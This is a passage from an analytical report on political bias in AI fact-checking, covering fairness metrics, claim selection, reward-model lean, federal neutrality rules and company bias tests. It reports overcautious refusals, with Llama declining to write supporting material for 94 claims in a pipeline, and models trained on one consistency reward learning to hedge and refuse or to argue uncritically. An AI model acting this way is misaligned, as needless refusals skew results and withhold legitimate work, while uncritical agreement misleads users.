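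|---|---|---|
| Equal verdict rates | The pipeline flags the same share of each side's claims as false | Whether the claims are false |
| Equal error rates | It wrongly flags the same share of each side's true claims, and misses the same share of each side's false ones | Bias in the gold labels or in the choice of claims |
| Equal treatment of matched claims | It gives a claim the same verdict whichever side makes it | Bias against the kinds of claim that one side usually makes |

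### Two sides with different numbers of false claims

Suppose sides A and B each make 100 claims, and 20 of A's and 35 of B's are false. A perfect checker flags exactly those claims. B's supporters may suspect bias because their side is flagged more often, even though every flag is correct.

Equal flagging would require errors. If the checker flags $x$ claims from each side, it makes at least $|x-20|$ errors on A's claims and $|x-35|$ on B's, and

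$$|x-20| + |x-35| \ge 15.$$

Flagging 20 claims from each side lets 15 of B's false claims through. Flagging 35 from each condemns 15 of A's true ones.

Equal error rates can also give both sides reason to complain. Suppose the checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones, whichever side makes them.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 16 of 20 | 28 of 35 |
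| True claims flagged | 16 of 80 | 13 of 65 |
| Total flags | 32 | 41 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 32% |

Side B's claims are flagged more often, but the flags on side A's claims are more often wrong. Adjusting the checker cannot remove both complaints. If one side makes more false claims and the checker sometimes flags true ones, then a checker with equal error rates for both sides cannot also have equally reliable flags for both.

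Equal error rates are still the best main standard for factual verdicts, because error rates are measured against the truth and a perfect checker would meet the standard. Testing for them takes many claims. With 80 true claims from A and 65 from B, the measured difference in the rate of wrongful flags has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a ten-point bias. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,400 true claims from each side.

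A checker that flags too many true claims can also hide a real difference between the sides. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), at one cut-off, GPT-5.4 mini caught 92% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false but cleared only 52% of those rated true or mostly true. With these error rates, it would flag about 57 of A's claims and 63 of B's, so the sides would look almost equally unreliable.

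### How the choice of claims changes the result

All these figures are for a pipeline that checks every claim. Suppose instead that a perfect checker checks only 40 claims from each side. If it picks them at random, it should find about 8 false claims from A and 14 from B. If it picks B's claims at random but searches A's for doubtful ones, it might find all 20 of A's false claims. A would then look worse than B, although every verdict was correct. Comparing error rates or testing matched claims would not reveal the problem, because both tests start after somebody has chosen the claims.

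Professional fact-checkers usually choose doubtful claims to check, so a party's share of "false" ratings is a poor estimate of how often its politicians are wrong. The PolitiFact collection used to test GPT-5.4 mini, for example, contains 1,758 false claims and 67 true ones. To compare parties, a designer should sample claims at random or select them by a published rule that applies to both parties, such as checking every factual claim in each leader's ten most-watched speeches.

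Community Notes offers a partial check on selection because ordinary users propose the notes. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 notes written on X between January 2023 and June 2024. Of these, 60% were on posts by Republicans. That figure alone could reflect the contributors' politics. For example, they proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 reached "helpful" status.

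However, notes on Republicans' posts also passed the bridging algorithm more often, 10.4% of the time compared with 6.8% for Democrats. Republicans' posts therefore received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' did. If contributors had targeted Republicans with weak notes, those notes would probably have passed less often. Republicans also did not post more than Democrats, who wrote more of the posts in a random sample of about 474,000.

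This is good evidence that the gap does not come only from biased fact-checkers. But it does not measure the true size of the gap, because the algorithm selects notes by whether both camps approve of them, not by accuracy. The ratio also fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when Renault and colleagues used only one of their methods to infer a user's party.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about account suspensions. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Twitter later suspended conservatives much more often, but conservatives had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when a panel made up only of Republicans rated the sites. A neutral rule could therefore have produced unequal suspensions, though the finding doesn't establish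 that Twitter's rules were neutral.

### Testing the same claim from different speakers

Attributing the same claim to different speakers tests a fact-checker for political bias without having to settle which party lies more. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four language models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to a person from China.

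In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave models PolitiFact claims with invented profiles of the people posting them. On 552 politically neutral claims, some profiles included "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". The researchers compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training shifted two models towards answering "false" for Republicans relative to Democrats, and shifted a third the other way. The largest shift was equivalent to about 2.6 percentage points in the probability of answering "false", and the other two to about one point or less.

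These shifts need a baseline, because training also changes how models react to details that have nothing to do with truth. In earlier runs, AlDahoul and Zaki found that a favourite-colour emoji in the profile could shift a model's answers more than either of the two smaller party effects did. An audit should therefore vary a few meaningless details as well as the party, and count a party effect only if it is larger than the effects of those details.

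The simplest protection is to hide the speaker's identity from the judge model unless the claim is about the speaker. All seven commercial models in the study gave less credence to someone when fact-checkers had rated two of their earlier posts false. A poor record is some evidence about a new claim, but a pipeline that has found direct evidence rarely needs it.

Hiding the speaker does not stop a model from rejecting too many true claims from all speakers. Without search or a profile, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 68% to 70% of the true claims false. Hiding the speaker also does not prevent bias over content. If a checker wrongly rejected every claim that a tax cut had raised growth, it would treat all speakers alike but still harm the party that makes this claim more often.

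### Whether training on truth creates a political lean

Developers train chatbots using scores from a reward model, a program that rates text. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) first reported that training reward models to score true statements higher could also make them score left-leaning statements higher.

The researchers used four collections of true and false statements: FEVER, the science questions in SciQ, the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained reward models of three sizes on each collection, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The 12 resulting types of model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written both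 statements, with instructions to keep them similar in style and length.

Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences instead of truth, also leaned left.

The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the topic's regression coefficient plus the overall coefficient of −0.050. A positive number means that right-leaning statements scored higher.

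| Topic | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.23 |

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left lean. The first was that the training data contained political opinions. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that the models had picked up on style. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a model could learn to penalise those words. To test this, they trained a very simple model that responds only to short runs of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the lean in that case. When trained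 on the other three collections, it did not clearly match the lean of the original models.

The experiment does not show that the reward models made errors. A statement in favour of stronger unions is mostly a value judgement, so it has no correct score. The researchers matched the pairs by topic and not by truth, so the left-leaning statement on climate may also contain more accurate facts. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's case better. The study is most useful as a warning to developers that a reward model trained only on facts can still score some policy positions above others. A chatbot trained with that reward model might learn to favour the same positions, but the researchers did not train one to find out.

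Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Fulay and colleagues raised, but did not test, the possibility that some of the lean comes from the language model on which the reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports this explanation. Fulay and colleagues used one family of base models in all 12 of their cases, so a replication with several families would help to separate the effect of the base model from that of the truth data.

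*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to be honest and harmless necessarily makes it lean left, because those aims match progressive values. The results on taxes and the death penalty count against this, at least as a claim about every issue. The aim of avoiding harm also doesn't consistently favor one party. Supporters and opponents of gun control, for example, both argue that their policy saves lives.

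### Bias in the search and in the judge

Bias in one component does not always affect the final verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) tested this with a pipeline in which Llama 3.1 8B first writes imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim. The pipeline then searches for real documents that resemble those articles. For each of 500 AVeriTeC claims, the researchers asked the model for articles supporting the claim, articles refuting it, and balanced articles.

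Llama refused at least once for 94 claims when asked for support, but for only two when asked for a refutation. For example, it wouldn't write passages supporting the claims that 5G causes COVID-19 or that leaked documents showed the Trump administration attacking the singer Billie Eilish. The prompts also changed the search results considerably, with the supporting and refuting versions having only 42% of their combined documents in common.

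The verdicts changed much less. Asking for support raised the share of "supported" verdicts by four percentage points, and asking for refutations or balance changed no label's share by more than one point. The judge may have relied on a few key documents that every version retrieved, or the different documents may have contained the same information.

These are changes in totals, so claims that moved in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The study also didn't sort claims by party. If one side's claims trigger more refusals, the pipeline will search less thoroughly for evidence that supports that side. A designer can log refusals by side. They can also have the model write a search query instead of an argument, since a query for evidence on 5G and COVID-19 doesn't require the model to endorse anything.

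A model's neutrality also depends on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, ranging from moral dilemmas and immigration policy to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They gave five models, all from 2024 or earlier, the same questions in three roles. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and had "debatable" as an option. They took sides much more often when they judged two written arguments or debated another model, even though the judges could declare a tie.

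Some of this difference is reasonable. A judge may prefer one argument only because it is better written, and the researchers found that judges did respond to reasoning and presentation. But many developers test a chatbot's answers for neutrality and then use the same model as a judge. A pipeline's designer should also test the model's neutrality when judging, with the prompt and labels it will use. The labels should include one for unresolved claims, because in an early test GPT-4o seldom took a neutral position unless the prompt included that option.

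### Who asks for fact-checks and how readers react

On X, users choose which claims to check and which chatbot checks them. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests sent to Grok and to Perplexity's chatbot between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

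Supporters of both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and both chatbots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate. Because rival chatbots agreed, one company's bias is less likely to explain the result. But the two models could share a bias, or the posts users chose to question could be unrepresentative.

The chatbots agreed with each other on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of those posts, one answered "true" and the other "false". The researchers then compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts.

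| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok on X with fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X with fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The fair target is therefore 64%, and both chatbots fell significantly short of it. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did better, and their agreement did not differ significantly from that among humans. These figures do not separate errors against Republicans from errors against Democrats, so they cannot show whether the two error rates were equal.

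In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the chatbots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two GPT-5.1 chatbots with opposite political leanings. One searched only left-leaning outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each was instructed to reflect the ideology of its sources. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again.

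| | Change in trust after a correct verdict | Change in trust after a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False headlines | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

The two numbers in each cell come from the two experiments. A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a correct one did good. The chatbot's politics mattered little, though in the first experiment, participants' trust in true headlines that were uncomfortable for their side rose less when they saw the chatbot as politically distant. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

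This does not conflict with the divided reactions to Grok, because Grok has a public reputation and these chatbots did not. Participants saw only examples of the outlets each chatbot used. An explicit accusation of bias may matter more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested warnings that a model leaned against the reader's party and found that perceived bias made models less persuasive.

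Letting readers choose a checker would sort them by party. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%, so a list of approved sources can change error rates even when the model is the same. Both chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible, which probably made them more alike than two partisan products would be.

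### The White House order on neutral AI

The United States government requires neutrality in the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles.

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
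- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order does not require equal verdict rates. A fact-checker that correctly flagged more of one party's claims would satisfy the truth-seeking principle. It would not violate the neutrality principle, because that principle concerns what developers intentionally build in. For the same reason, an unintended lean like the one Fulay and colleagues measured would not clearly violate the neutrality principle.

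*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how to apply the order. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the two principles to their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report violations. Sellers must provide documents about the model, an acceptable use policy and a way to submit complaints. Agencies may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. OMB does not require a specific test or set a passing score. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

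Agencies are still turning this into contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued AI contract language ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The Pentagon issued its own guidance in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

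The best case for the order is that a government should not pay for tools that sacrifice accuracy to any political aim. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. It does not restrict private sales, and it allows a company to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its model's instructions. Disclosing the standards behind a verdict is good practice for a fact-checker anyway.

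The strongest objection to the order is that it lets the government decide what counts as dogma. Its list of suspect ideas includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", but researchers can test whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race. A company seeking a contract might avoid reporting such research even when it is sound, which would violate epistemic neutrality. Brookings, an American think tank, questions what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

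### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

*Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model checks each answer for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

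Anthropic published *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* a month later. The test, Paired Prompts, gives a model the same task from opposing political sides, such as writing an essay on why one party's health policy is better and then one for the other party. The main judge, a Claude model, checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 and above GPT-5, which scored 89%.

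Stray and colleagues, who define neutrality as approval from both sides, criticise company tests for using opaque methods, considering only the American left–right divide and not asking people to rate the answers. The first criticism applies less to Anthropic, which released its prompts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used Anthropic's 60 categories and nine task types to build a new set of 3,240 prompt pairs.

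Training a model to pass one such test can create a different problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for an equal tone across paired prompts learned to hedge and refuse, while one rewarded only for equal helpfulness learned to argue uncritically for whatever the prompt requested. Combining the two rewards prevented both problems.

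Paired prompts test whether a model treats opposing requests alike. That standard works well for essays and arguments, but it works for factual verdicts only if the evidence supports both claims equally. A model that helped equally with "explain why vaccines cause autism" and "explain why they don't" would score well for even-handedness but produce false balance. Neither company's test measures how often a model wrongly rejects each party's true claims, so a good score on either is weak evidence that the model would be a neutral fact-checker.

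### Whether neutrality can only be approximated

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that no AI system can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. But it follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so a system can still come closer to it. The paper proposes eight techniques for doing this, which apply to single answers, whole systems or the range of systems available to the public. For example, a model can present several reasonable views or disclose its political lean, and varied models on the market can offset one another's biases.

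The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing for value-laden claims. Any choice of which views are "reasonable" excludes somebody, and the choice of a poverty line or a definition of "failed" can help one party. The argument is weaker for settled facts. A pipeline that correctly reports a council vote of 7 to 2 is not merely approximating neutrality, because no more neutral answer exists. A designer who accepts the argument should say which claims it covers, or it could become an excuse for avoidable errors.

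### The case that fact-checkers are biased and the case that they are not

People who believe that automated fact-checking favours the left can point to some evidence. NewsBench found that three of four chatbots mostly leaned left in the answers that failed its neutrality test. Reward models show a similar lean, and most pipelines learn from verdicts by journalists and academics, whom many conservatives distrust. These critics can also object that it is circular to justify uneven verdicts by saying that one side makes more false claims. If biased institutions decide what is false, their labels will show the side they oppose making more false claims, whether or not it does.

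Defenders can reply that the gap persists when people outside those institutions make the judgements, as with Community Notes and the panel of Republicans who rated news sites. They can add that forcing equal totals would mean approving false claims or rejecting true ones. A chatbot that leans left on abortion may also still report unemployment figures accurately.

Both sides could be partly right, since one party may share more falsehoods while a checker also treats that party unfairly. Calculating the checker's error rates against each of two panels' labels, with one panel trusted by each side, would help to separate these effects. In the example with 20 and 35 false claims, suppose that the panel trusted by B changes ten of B's labels from "false" to "true" and agrees with all the others. By that panel's labels, the checker that looked perfect has wrongly flagged 10 of B's 75 true claims,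 or 13%, and none of A's. But even by those labels, B made 25 false claims and A made 20.
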